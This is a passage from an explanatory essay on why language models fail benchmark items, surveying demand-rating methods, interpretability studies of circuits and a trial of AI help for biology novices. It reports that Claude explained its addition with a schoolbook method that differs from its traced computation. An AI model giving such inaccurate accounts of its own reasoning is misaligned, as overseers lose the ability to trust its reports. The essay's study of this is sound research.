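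The profile therefore correctly suggests that the model will find the hard problems more difficult, but it badly underestimates how much more. Multiplying the three chances gives closer estimates, 20% at level 4 and 4% at level 5. This is a rough calculation for one model and one benchmark, and other demands may also have lowered the score. But it suggests that each high demand in an item can be a separate chance to fail, which an average would hide.

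### What benchmarks demand

Zhou and colleagues also checked whether the 20 benchmarks in their collection measure what their builders intended. Demands for the intended ability had to average at least level 2, with a standard deviation of at least 1 across items, and all other demands had to average below level 2.

No benchmark met both conditions. MedCalcBench, for example, is meant to test medical calculations, but the only demand that met the first condition was attention and scanning. Its results may therefore depend more on finding the right details in a patient's record than on doing the calculation.

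The second condition is very strict, since difficult mathematics usually takes a long time and requires careful reading. A benchmark that fails it can still have value. The ratings are more useful for finding specific problems, such as a logic test whose items all have about the same logical difficulty.

*KLEAR* (2026), a separate project, used simpler scales to analyze 7,340 questions from three Korean benchmarks. One scale measures how specialized the required knowledge is, and the other measures how hard it is to apply that knowledge to the case in the question. For 39.6% of the questions, a model needed specialized knowledge but only had to recall it. A high score on those questions would be poor evidence that a model can apply what it knows.

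### Does the method identify causes?

The Nature paper describes the method as providing "causal explanation and prediction". For example, it argues that the Qwen model's score on GSM8K would hardly change if its quantitative reasoning fell from 4.5 to 3, but would drop a lot if that ability fell to 1. This is plausible, but nobody tested it by lowering the ability. The evidence consists of correlations between ratings and results.

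Researchers could test the explanation directly by changing one demand at a time. For example, they could rewrite an item to reduce its logical demand from level 4 to level 2 while keeping its length, subject and answer format the same. If the explanation is right, the change should mainly help models whose logical reasoning is between those levels and do little for models that fail because they lack the necessary knowledge.

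The scales might also miss the cause of a failure. The team based them on research into human, animal and artificial intelligence, and chose categories that people can understand. This makes the explanations readable, but models can fail in ways that don't fit the categories. For example, no scale specifically covers recognizing the letters inside a token or copying a long row of identical checkers. A model that lacks one of these skills could get a low estimate for attention or reasoning instead.

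Some items in the supplement show other ways an explanation can go wrong. One question is about a celebrity who can either ignore rumours, which the public will then believe, or deny them and draw more attention to them. Both GPT-4o and the human raters gave it level 5 for modelling other minds, but GPT-4o answered it correctly. The model may have guessed, since there were only four options. The rating may also be too high, since level 5 implies that only one person in 10,000 could answer the question, which is hard to believe. The team acknowledges that in cases like this either the raters are wrong or something outside the scales affected the result.

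The opposite case is an item rated no higher than level 3 that GPT-4o failed. The question is which position the Estonian politician Siim Kallas held after he was foreign minister. The passage gives no dates for his posts in the Estonian government, and the listed answer is a post at the European Commission, which he took up in 2004. But Kallas became Estonia's finance minister in 1999, so GPT-4o may have failed because the answer key is wrong, which a demand rating can't reveal.

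### What remains unpredictable

Zhou and colleagues list several reasons why their predictions can't be perfect:

- A model can guess the answer or remember it from training.
- The same model can give different answers to the same prompt.
- Two wordings of a question can get the same ratings but different answers.
- The grader or the rater can make a mistake.
- The scales may leave out something that matters.

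The team argues that mistakes in grading and rating make the method look weaker than it is, and that better models will reduce these mistakes. This is reasonable, but fewer mistakes won't solve the problem of wording. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct compared 9.8 and 9.11 correctly in one format and incorrectly in another. The comparison would presumably get the same ratings in both formats, so the ratings couldn't explain why the model passed in one and failed in the other.

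Predictions were also less reliable for reasoning models. GPT-4o's AUROC fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks, while o1's fell from 0.85 to 0.71. The team attributes this to the collection having too few very hard items and to its benchmarks covering different combinations of demands. If so, adding harder and more varied items should improve the predictions. Alternatively, reasoning models may fail for reasons the scales don't measure well. Testing o1 on harder items with known demands would help distinguish these explanations.

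### Has anyone repeated it with newer models?

All 15 models are old, and the most capable of them, o1, dates from 2024. The items came from benchmarks published in 2024, and the team excluded benchmarks on which models such as GPT-4 scored above 75%. Since o1 passed 84.3% of the items, today's leading models would probably fail very few. Faulty answer keys could account for a larger share of those failures. The team proposes a second rubric to divide the items now rated 5+ into levels from 5 to 10+.

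Nobody seems to have published an independent test of the predictions on leading models from 2026. The project's website, *ADeLe v1.0* from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, shows profiles only for the original 15 models and invites other researchers to submit results. Microsoft says GPT-5 is better than standard models at logic, mathematics and interpreting what users want, but gives no ability levels for it. In 2026, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used the demand ratings to predict failures before a model answers, but their team includes one of ADeLe's authors.

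An independent team could run a current model on some rated benchmarks, then publish forecasts of its results on other rated benchmarks before testing it on them. The team should compare the full method's forecasts with forecasts from the single difficulty rating, which came within 0.05 of the full method on new benchmarks.

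## Can a model's internal computation explain its errors?

Demand ratings describe the task, but the cause of an error may be inside the model. Sandoval's work on 9.8 and 9.11 is an example of mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers examine and change a network's internal activity to try to find out what procedures it has learned.

A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each token in the text. Every layer adds to these lists, mainly through attention heads and neurons. Attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's, while neurons respond to patterns within a single token's list. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to score every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities.

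A circuit is a small set of these parts that researchers propose as the computation behind a particular behaviour. Researchers mainly test circuits by ablation, which means replacing a part's output with something uninformative, such as its average over many other prompts, and checking whether the answer changes. A part is necessary if ablating it ruins the answer, and the circuit seems to be sufficient if ablating everything outside it leaves the answer intact. Sandoval used a related method called patching, which replaces a part's output with the output that the same part produced on a different prompt.

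### How GPT-2 small chooses a name

The standard example comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found 26 heads that do most of this task, in three main steps:

1. One group of heads detects that "John" has appeared twice.
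2. A second group, called S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject), uses this signal to steer later heads away from "John".
3. The "name mover" heads then copy the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its score.

The team found these heads by working backwards from the answer. They replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence with three different names and no repeats, and let the change reach only selected later parts of the model. To check that the name movers copy names, they calculated what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

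When the team ablated the name movers, other heads that normally do little took over the copying. Ablation can therefore make a part seem unimportant even when it matters a lot in ordinary use.

### Circuits that are right when the model is wrong

GPT-2 small scores the correct name higher than the repeated name in over 99% of such sentences, so the 26 heads describe how the model succeeds. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) asked whether circuits like this one also explain the model's mistakes.

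They calculated two rates. Correct agreement is the share of the model's correct answers that the circuit also gives. Error agreement is the share of the model's errors on which the circuit gives the same wrong answer. The table shows both rates for four circuits on the name task, with everything outside the circuit replaced by average values.

| How researchers found the circuit | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
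|---|---|---|
| By hand (the 26 heads) | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, which removes connections that barely affect the output | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| Edge Pruning, which learns which connections to keep | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| EAP-IG, which estimates the importance of all connections at once | 99.1% | 41.7% |

There are only two names to choose from, so a circuit that doesn't reproduce an error must give the right answer. The 26 heads give the right answer in about 85% of the cases the model gets wrong. The three automated methods were designed to match the model's own output, including its mistakes, so nothing in their objective favoured right answers.

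An average would hide this problem, because the model made only 884 errors in 100,000 prompts. Overall, the 26 heads give the same answer as the model about 98.8% of the time. But a rule that always picks the correct name would match the model 99.1% of the time, and that rule contains no information about why the model fails.

Part of the gap arises because models make many of their mistakes on close decisions, where two answers have nearly equal scores and a small difference between circuit and model can change the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared errors with correct answers that were equally close. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, a circuit with 2% of the connections in Llama 3.1 8B had 80.0% correct agreement overall, but only 46.7% on the equally close answers, below the 54.9% error agreement. Closeness didn't explain the whole gap, however. On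 the easier ARC questions, gaps of 15 to 21 percentage points remained for Gemma 2 at several circuit sizes, and all the circuits for the name task still had a gap.

One circuit reproduced errors well. It came from a four-layer model that has to name the next argument in the description of a Python function, choosing from 14 candidates. The circuit matched 69.4% of the model's errors and a similar share of its correct answers (65.6%), but it still missed about a third of each.

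When Zhang and colleagues gave errors more weight in an ACDC search on the name task, making them count for half of the total, error agreement rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but correct agreement fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

### Where the missing errors came from

The team then looked for the parts the original circuit had left out. A search program added heads to the circuit's 26, using a score that rose when the circuit reproduced the model's errors and fell when it gained extra parts or lost correct answers. The program made 63 additions, each a head at a particular position in the sentence.

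On 26,000 new prompts, the circuit's agreement with the model on its 225 errors rose from 32 (14.2%) to 169 (75.1%), while agreement on correct answers slipped from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions with the same structure reached at most 41.3% agreement on errors, and biasing the circuit towards the repeated name reached 20.4%, so the choice of heads matters. Explaining the errors also took many more parts than explaining the successes.

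Most of the 137 newly reproduced errors seem to involve the object being given, such as the bone in "gave a bone to". Information about the object changes the signal that should steer the name movers away from the repeated name. When the team put only this changed signal into the original circuit, the circuit produced the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts.

They also tested the object directly by replacing the information that the extended circuit's added heads read from it with information from a version of the same sentence about a snack. This restored the right name on 107 prompts. When they repeated the test while holding the steering signal fixed, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared, so the object acts partly through that signal and partly in some other way. Nobody knows which property of the word causes the errors.

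This explanation is unusually complete because it identifies a cause for a particular wrong answer and a change that reverses it. But it covers a choice between two names in a very small model, and it leaves 56 of the 225 errors unexplained.

### A signal that tracks failure without causing it

Internal activity can also predict failure without explaining it. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave GPT-2 small 300 prompts of the same kind. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates a model's activity into thousands of "features" that people can often label, and looked for features that were more active when the model failed.

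The strongest was a feature labelled "cryptographic keys", which was about 56 times as active on failures as on successes. It responded to sentences in which someone gives "the keys", and the model failed 42 of the 45 prompts containing such sentences. The obvious explanation is that the model confuses door keys with encryption keys and loses track of the names.

But when the researchers removed the feature's contribution, the model got 2 of the 45 prompts right instead of 3. They then generated new sets of prompts with five random seeds. The model kept failing on "the keys" in 75% to 93% of cases, but this feature was the best predictor of failure in only one of the five sets, so the results don't support it as the cause.

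The scoring may explain some of the failures. An answer counted as correct only if its first word was the correct name, so a continuation such as "gave the keys to the" would fail even if the model preferred the correct name to the wrong one. Reading the 42 failed answers would show how many contain the wrong name.

### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Arithmetic is closer to what benchmarks measure. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how Llama 3 8B answers prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and found similar results in three other models, including Llama 3 70B. These models read each of the numbers tested as a single token, so they can't directly work digit by digit as people do on paper.

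The team found that the model uses what they call a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each apply a partial rule, rather than a general procedure or a memorized list of answers. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds when the result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Another kind of neuron responds when the first number is even. Each rule adds a little to the score of 158, and together they make it the highest.

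To test this, the team grouped the most important neurons by rule and switched off one group at a time. On problems to which the rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. Switching off neurons for several rules relevant to a problem did much more damage than switching off the same number of neurons for irrelevant rules. These experiments strongly support the account of correct answers.

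The account of wrong answers is weaker. The team first suspected that too few rules apply to the problems the model fails, but in a comparison of 50 failed and 50 passed problems, more rules applied to the failed ones. The rules did give the correct answer slightly less total support on the failed problems. That fits the theory, but it comes close to restating that the model favored a wrong answer. The team did not test whether strengthening the weak rules would make the model get those problems right.

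### Sound parts overridden by faulty ones

In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) tried to correct the errors they studied. They tested seven models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, on closing the brackets in a line of code. After `print(str(str(123`, for example, the model needs three closing brackets, which it can write as a single token. All seven models always got one or two brackets right, but most did badly with three or four. The four GPT-2 models never got four right.

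The team measured which answer each attention head supported on its own. Most heads were reliable only for a particular bracket count, and many raised the scores of wrong answers along with the right one. But one head in CodeLlama 7B was almost 100% accurate for all four bracket counts, while the full model averaged 96%. The researchers concluded that models fail because unreliable parts outweigh the reliable ones.

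They then multiplied the output of the most reliable heads by between 1.1 and 2. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening ten heads raised accuracy on three and four brackets from 0% to about 100%, so the model must already have contained the information it needed. This is similar to elicitation, except that the researchers changed the network instead of the prompt.

The repair is less conclusive evidence of what caused the failure. In Pythia 6.9B, two non-overlapping sets of four heads each fixed the problem, so a successful repair doesn't identify a unique fault. Weakening only the unreliable heads would test for interference more directly. Strengthening parts that contribute to the task can also lower accuracy. In GPT-2 Medium, boosting ten heads fixed the problem, but also boosting five heads found by an ordinary circuit search reduced accuracy from about 100% to 4%.

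To check for side effects, the team ran HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, on the models with 20 heads strengthened. CodeLlama 7B solved one problem fewer than before, Pythia solved one more, and Llama 2 7B solved nine more, raising its score from 11.6% to 17.1%. Nobody traced why Llama 2 had previously failed those nine problems.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

In the best-known tracing of a commercial model, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly adds two-digit numbers (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). They built a substitute for the model's neurons from 30 million features that are easier to interpret, then traced which features influenced which others on a given prompt.

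Researchers found that a model adding 36 and 59 uses two paths in parallel. One estimates that the answer is near 92. The other works out the last digit from a memorized fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Combining the two gives 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

When the team asked the model how it had got 95, its answer described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, but the team had traced a different computation. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add separately. This is another reason to be cautious about what models write about their own reasoning.

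An experiment on a different prompt supports the proposed path for the last digit. The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active when the model predicted the year in a journal citation. This prompt doesn't look like arithmetic, but the model had to add the volume number, 36, to the year before the journal was founded, 1959. When the team swapped in the feature for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which fits the explanation because 9 plus 9 ends in 8.

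If this explanation is right, and the model sometimes estimates the size badly but gets the last digit right, some of its wrong answers should be off by exactly ten, such as 85 or 105 instead of 95. A simple test would be to count how often this happens in a large set of sums.

This method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are ones where it worked. The substitute also reproduces the model imperfectly, so they check its predictions by intervening in the original model.

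### Do circuits belong to particular tasks?

A circuit that explains a task should be consistent, meaning that mostly the same parts matter from one example to the next. It should also be specific, meaning that removing it harms that task more than others. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested both properties on six tasks, including addition, the name task and ARC questions, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters.

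The results depended on the size of the parts. Circuits made of attention heads and whole blocks of neurons were consistent but not specific. With EAP-IG, one of two search methods, a median of 88.6% of the parts in an example's circuit also appeared in at least half of the task's other circuits. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific but less consistent, with a median of 3.9% instead of 88.6%.

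The two search methods also identified different parts as important. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. For the same task, the circuits from the two methods had an overlap of 0.23 at the level of heads and blocks. Circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did, which is a serious problem for treating a circuit as the explanation of a particular ability.

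A circuit can also mix several procedures without the usual tests revealing it. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, combined addition with a task in which the model reads what each of several boxes contains and then says what is in one of them. They got these results for Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where 1 means the circuit matches the full model's preference for the right answer and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit.

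| Prompts used to find the circuit | Result on addition | Result on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit in the last row seems to combine different mechanisms, even though it looks like a good explanation of both tasks. Most of its connections belong to the separate circuits for addition or boxes.

The same thing can happen within one task. Rai, Geva and Yao made 136 comparisons between two versions of a task, for example with different wording or more items. The circuit for each version also worked on the other in only 43 of these comparisons. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for retrieving the first item in a list scored 0.93 on that item but 0.27 when the model had to retrieve the eighth. Benchmark items usually vary much more than this, so a single circuit for "reasoning" on a whole benchmark may be a mixture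 that doesn't describe any individual answer well.

### Explaining one benchmark question

One response is to look for a separate circuit for each question. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) did this in small models for questions from benchmarks such as MMLU. Its main example uses Llama 3.2 1B, which has 386,713 connections between its heads and blocks of neurons. On average, a circuit with 1.3% of a model's connections recovered about 60% of the model's behaviour on an MMLU question.

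An existing search method did badly on single questions because it gave high scores to connections that contributed little. On astronomy questions, it needed about a quarter of the connections to do better than a random selection. Wu and Barez found that the circuit for a paraphrase of a question often worked when the circuit for the original did not, so they generated many candidates and kept the best.

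They also had to change how they judged a circuit. On one marketing question, the model assigned the correct option slightly less probability than the average wrong one. A circuit that favoured the correct option scored 2.15 on the older measure, on which 1 is supposed to be perfect. It scored 0 on their new measure, which penalizes any departure from the model's behaviour in either direction. The change is sensible because a circuit that does better than the model isn't a good explanation of it, which is also why Zhang and colleagues look at errors separately.

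Still, 1.3% of the connections in Llama 3.2 1B is about 5,000, and a list that long doesn't explain an answer. It narrows down where to look, but someone then has to work out what the parts do. In one of the paper's examples, the model correctly chooses a bone disorder as the cause of leg pain in a patient with sarcoidosis. A useful explanation would show whether the model linked the disease or its treatment to the bone damage, or relied on a superficial cue in the answer options.

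AI agents may eventually do some of this work. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave agents 84 circuits in tiny models for which the researchers already had correct explanations. The agents proposed a role for each part of a circuit and wrote code to test it. The best agent at sorting parts into five categories got 79% right, and the best at describing the circuits' tasks got 83% right. Detailed descriptions of the parts were worse, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1. The stronger agents usually had reasonable ideas but often failed to test them properly. Only 52% of GPT-5.4's code runs finished without an error.

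### Larger models and longer answers

Nearly all of these experiments explain the choice of a single token. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer, and each one depends on the earlier ones. To trace the cause of a wrong answer, researchers must first find the token where the reasoning began to go wrong.

Some mistakes may be visible inside the network even earlier. *Physics of Language Models*, a 2024 study of small models trained on artificial mathematics problems, examined the models' internal activity for signs of which quantities they treated as necessary and ready to calculate. When these signs were wrong, the written solution was often wrong too, and the study detected some mistakes before the model wrote its first step. Such signs help predict failure, but the "cryptographic keys" feature shows that a signal can predict failure without causing it.

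The largest models in which researchers have traced an error to internal parts and repaired it seem to have about 8 billion parameters. Sandoval repaired one such model's comparison of 9.8 and 9.11. Rai, Moran and colleagues strengthened 30 reliable attention heads in another, Llama 3 8B, and its accuracy at multiplication rose from 74.1% to 80.1%. Both models date from 2024, and both experiments used problems made for the purpose rather than a published benchmark. Nikankin and colleagues intervened in a 70-billion-parameter model, but they did so to make its correct answers wrong, which is easier than correcting wrong ones.

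*Uncovering Why LLMs Fail* (2026), a more recent attempt, suggests that a diagnosis may add little. It describes repairs for models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. In the smaller model, repairs matched to the diagnosed failure pattern reduced failures by 3.0 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points for repairs meant for the wrong pattern and 4.0 for a generic review of the answer. A combined method did better than all of these, but if repairs for the right pattern work hardly better than repairs for the wrong one, the improvement is poor evidence that the diagnosis was correct.

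Benchmarks for agents pose a further problem because experiments inside the network need behaviour stable enough to study. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) reports plans to intervene in models that use tools. The plan for the ACEBench benchmark required at least 0.80 agreement between a model's choices on original and reworded items. Agreement was 0.56, and the researchers dropped ACEBench from that part of the study.

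For long runs, intervening on the recorded steps is currently more practical than intervening on the network. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes a system that changes one step of an agent's failed run, such as a tool call, and reruns everything after it. If the run then succeeds, the changed step was a cause of the failure. The system turned a substantial share of failed runs into successes on four benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, web questions and medical browsing. This shows a developer which step to correct, but not what computation in the network led to it.

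## How far can a benchmark score be trusted without an explanation?

Researchers can rarely trace a wrong answer to a computation inside a large model, so nearly everyone who uses a benchmark score does so without a full explanation. How much this matters depends on what the score is used for. A buyer may want to know which of two models is better, and an analyst may want to know whether models are improving. An employer wants to know how a model will do at work, and a regulator wants to know whether it is dangerous.

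Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, distinguishes how a benchmark ranks models from the level of their scores. The ranking can guide developers towards better models even if all the scores are too high, but certifying that a model is ready for use requires the level to be accurate too. A developer who misreads a score while building a model usually loses some training time. If a finished model is wrongly certified because of its score, the harm usually falls on people who had no part in the test.

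### When a ranking needs no explanation

The best evidence that benchmark rankings can be trusted without explanations comes from image recognition. In 2019, researchers collected new test photographs for ImageNet, a standard benchmark for recognizing objects. Koyejo recounts that models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new photographs, but their ranking hardly changed. Someone who picked the best model from the old scores would have chosen well without knowing why the models got photographs wrong.

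Suppose Model A can answer 80% of a benchmark's items and Model B 70%, but 10% of the answer keys are wrong and neither model ever matches a wrong key. If the wrong keys are spread evenly, A will score about 72% and B about 63%. Both scores are too low, but the order is right. If B's developers also trained it on thousands of similar questions, and this added 12 points to its score, B would score about 75% and rank above A.

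Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, is concerned with the second kind of problem. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning." He thinks they are broken but fixable and have driven progress anyway. Language models make rankings less reliable, according to *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, a Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems article about the book. They train on huge amounts of web text, so the people comparing them don't know how much practice each model has had on tasks like those in the test.

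Hardt, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and Florian Dorner call this "training on the test task" in a 2025 paper. It distorts comparisons between families of models, even though it isn't cheating and doesn't require any test items to be in the training data. They propose giving every model the same practice on the task before testing it.

A buyer who only wants a ranking doesn't need to know why each model failed each item, but does need some reason to believe that factors other than ability affect all the models' scores about equally. Faulty grading can affect some models more than others. DeepSeek-R1 moved from near the bottom of the GSM8K ranking to near the top after the benchmark was revised, presumably because the old faults had hurt it more than other models. An easy check is to repeat the comparison with new items and a second prompt format. If the order changes, the buyer needs to find out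 why.

### Tracking progress

Greg Burnham makes a broader case for benchmarks in Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026). The questions include whether AI can do whole jobs, how far models with downloadable weights trail the leading models, and whether AI can do AI research. Few of these questions require explaining a model's individual answers.

Epoch AI's index of general capability combines many benchmarks into one number, which works because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. Burnham says it is still an open question why they do. Developers may be improving each subject separately, for instance by obtaining training data for each, or there may be an underlying general ability. The index can show that progress has sped up whichever explanation is correct.

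The reason a model scores well matters more for forecasting. If developers improve models in each subject separately, models may lag in any field that nobody pays to improve. If the ability is general, they should improve in that field along with the rest. Burnham has some evidence that the ability is general. Models have become better at puzzles from an undisclosed game that developers probably didn't train them on. They also build large programs nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. It is less clear how far this extends to tasks that are hard to check.

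The size of an improvement is harder to interpret than its direction. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, a forum post, points out that scores can loosely rank models and mark milestones but don't measure progress in natural units. If a benchmark has 10 easy items, 80 medium ones and 10 hard ones, a modest improvement that lets a model solve the medium items raises its score from 10% to 90%. A much larger improvement that lets it solve the hard items adds only ten points, so progress seems to stall on the graph.

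Scores can also level off because items are broken, as the audit of SWE-bench Verified showed. Before claiming that progress has slowed, an analyst should therefore find out what kinds of failure remain. Reading a random sample of 50 failures may be enough, because the claim is about the whole set of items rather than any one answer.

### The case against relying on scores

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticize benchmarks. It sorts the problems into nine groups, including poor documentation, unclear definitions of what is being measured, narrow coverage, commercial pressure, gaming, and risks that nobody thought to test for.

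One of their examples is a serious problem for the argument from stable rankings. A model seemed to detect collapsed lungs accurately in X-ray images, but it had learned to detect chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat the condition. Its performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed the images with drains. A fresh set of images from the same hospitals would probably have left the model's rank unchanged, since many of the new patients would have had drains too. But that rank would still have been misleading for untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

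Outsiders often can't check a published score either. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study of 24 language model benchmarks in which only four came with the scripts needed to reproduce the results. They also complain that benchmarks reveal little about how models make mistakes, which regulators need to know. They conclude that benchmarks alone can't provide the safety assurances policymakers want. The European Union's AI Act nevertheless makes benchmarks one factor in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

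The review is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does, because the team found papers by following citations from one well-known critique and kept only those that were mainly about flaws. Many of the flaws affect models' scores more than their ranking, so much of the criticism does not undermine Hardt's defence of rankings.

Bean and colleagues do provide frequencies. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, searched titles and abstracts for keywords, and used a language model and then experts to remove papers that didn't fit. That left 445 benchmarks. A team of 29 experts coded them on 21 questions, such as how the builders defined what they were measuring and chose the items. The coding involved judgment, and when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

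Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, though nearly half of those definitions concerned contested ideas such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

That last figure matters even for a simple ranking. Suppose two models score 80% and 78% on 500 items, a gap of ten items. If the first passes 40 items that the second fails, and the second passes 30 that the first fails, two equally good models would show a gap at least that large by chance about a quarter of the time.

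Of the team's eight recommendations, error analysis comes closest to requiring an explanation. Builders should study the common failures and check whether they reflect a weakness in the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Failures on a reasoning benchmark support its validity if they result from bad reasoning, but the benchmark needs changing if they result from the answer format.

### Redesigning a weak set of items

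The eight recommendations might apply as follows to an invented benchmark of 100 word problems copied from a tutoring website and promoted as a test of "reasoning".

| Recommendation | Weak version | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Define the construct | "Reasoning" | Choosing and ordering the calculations that a short problem requires |
| Measure only the construct | Four options to guess from | Free answers, plus separate items for arithmetic alone |
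| Choose representative items | Whatever the website had | Equal numbers of problems with two, three, four and five calculations |
| State the limits of reused material | No mention of the source | A comparison of scores on the old problems and on new ones |
| Prepare for contamination | All items public | New numbers, with half the problems kept private |
| Use statistics | One score from one run | Repeated runs and margins of error |
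| Analyse the errors | None | Two people read 50 failures from each model |
| Justify the claim | None | A check against real tasks, such as correcting invoices |

The most useful change is to turn each problem into a family of variants, each of which alters one thing. One of the original problems might be: "Tea costs $3 and cake costs $4. Maya buys 2 teas and 3 cakes and pays with a $20 note. How much change does she get?" The next table shows a family built from this problem, with invented results for two models across 100 such families.

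| Version | What changes | Answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | $2 | 80% | 80% |
| Reworded | The sentences, but not the facts | $2 | 79% | 77% |
| New numbers | 3 teas at $2 and 2 cakes at $5 | $4 | 78% | 55% |
| Large numbers | 212 teas, 347 cakes and $2,100 | $76 | 41% | 51% |
| Irrelevant number | The café is 300 metres from Maya's office | $2 | 78% | 76% |
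| Extra step | Cakes are half price today | $8 | 74% | 48% |
| Large numbers, arithmetic only | 2,100 − (212 × 3 + 347 × 4) | 76 | 43% | 90% |

The two models have the same score on the original problems but seem to have different weaknesses. Model A copes with new numbers and an extra step, but does about as badly on the large-number problem as on the arithmetic alone, so it can apparently work out what to calculate but can't do the calculation reliably. Model B is good at the arithmetic but loses 25 points when the numbers are new, so it probably remembers many of the original answers.

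The builders can test these explanations by giving both models a calculator. Model A's score on the large-number problems should rise to nearly 78%, but Model B's should barely improve. If either prediction fails, at least one of the explanations is wrong.

Changing one demand without affecting another is difficult. The sentence about the office adds a number but also makes the problem longer, so the builders should add another version with a harmless sentence without a number. New numbers may be harder to work with, so each family needs several sets of numbers. Versions of the same problem also aren't independent, so the builders should treat each family as a unit when they calculate margins of error. With 100 families and one run each, luck could easily explain a drop of two points but not one of 25.

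Humanity's First Exam also uses families of items, but its variations keep the logic the same, so they are good for measuring consistency but not for finding out which demand makes a model fail. The redesigned set needs at least seven times as many runs as the original, and people have to check every version. That extra work may not be worth it for a developer who only wants to know whether this week's model is better than last week's.

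### From biology tests to the laboratory

Predicting performance at work requires knowing which demands the work shares with the test and which it adds. A trial of AI help in a biology laboratory shows how much the added demands can matter.

By mid-2025, leading models were outscoring experts on tests of biological knowledge and of planning and troubleshooting laboratory procedures, raising concern that AI could help beginners produce dangerous viruses. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models with such scores would help beginners in practice. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to have access to AI models and the internet, and 76 to have the internet alone. The team chose the models for their scores on biology benchmarks and provided them without the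 usual safety filters.

Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The main measure was how many completed three core tasks that together model the production of a virus, using a stand-in chosen for the study. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27.0% and 12.0%.

So few participants succeeded that AI could have more than doubled the chance of success or cut it by three-quarters (the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62). The AI group did better on other measures. On the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. The pooled estimate across tasks is that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely,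 but the range of uncertainty again includes no benefit.

Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap between test scores and results:

- Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, but a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.
- Participants may not have got the best out of the models. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture, for example.
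- Some skills are easier to learn by watching. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.
- The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the cloning task.

Each reason leads to a different forecast. If the main obstacle was the models' mistakes, better models should remove it. If beginners were asking the wrong questions, training or a better interface might help more. If beginners lacked manual skill, none of these would help much. The trial didn't separate these causes, and its models are now more than a year old, so it is poor evidence of how much today's models would help. But it does give good reason not to treat a benchmark score as a forecast of what a beginner can do.

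### Guessing the rest from one success

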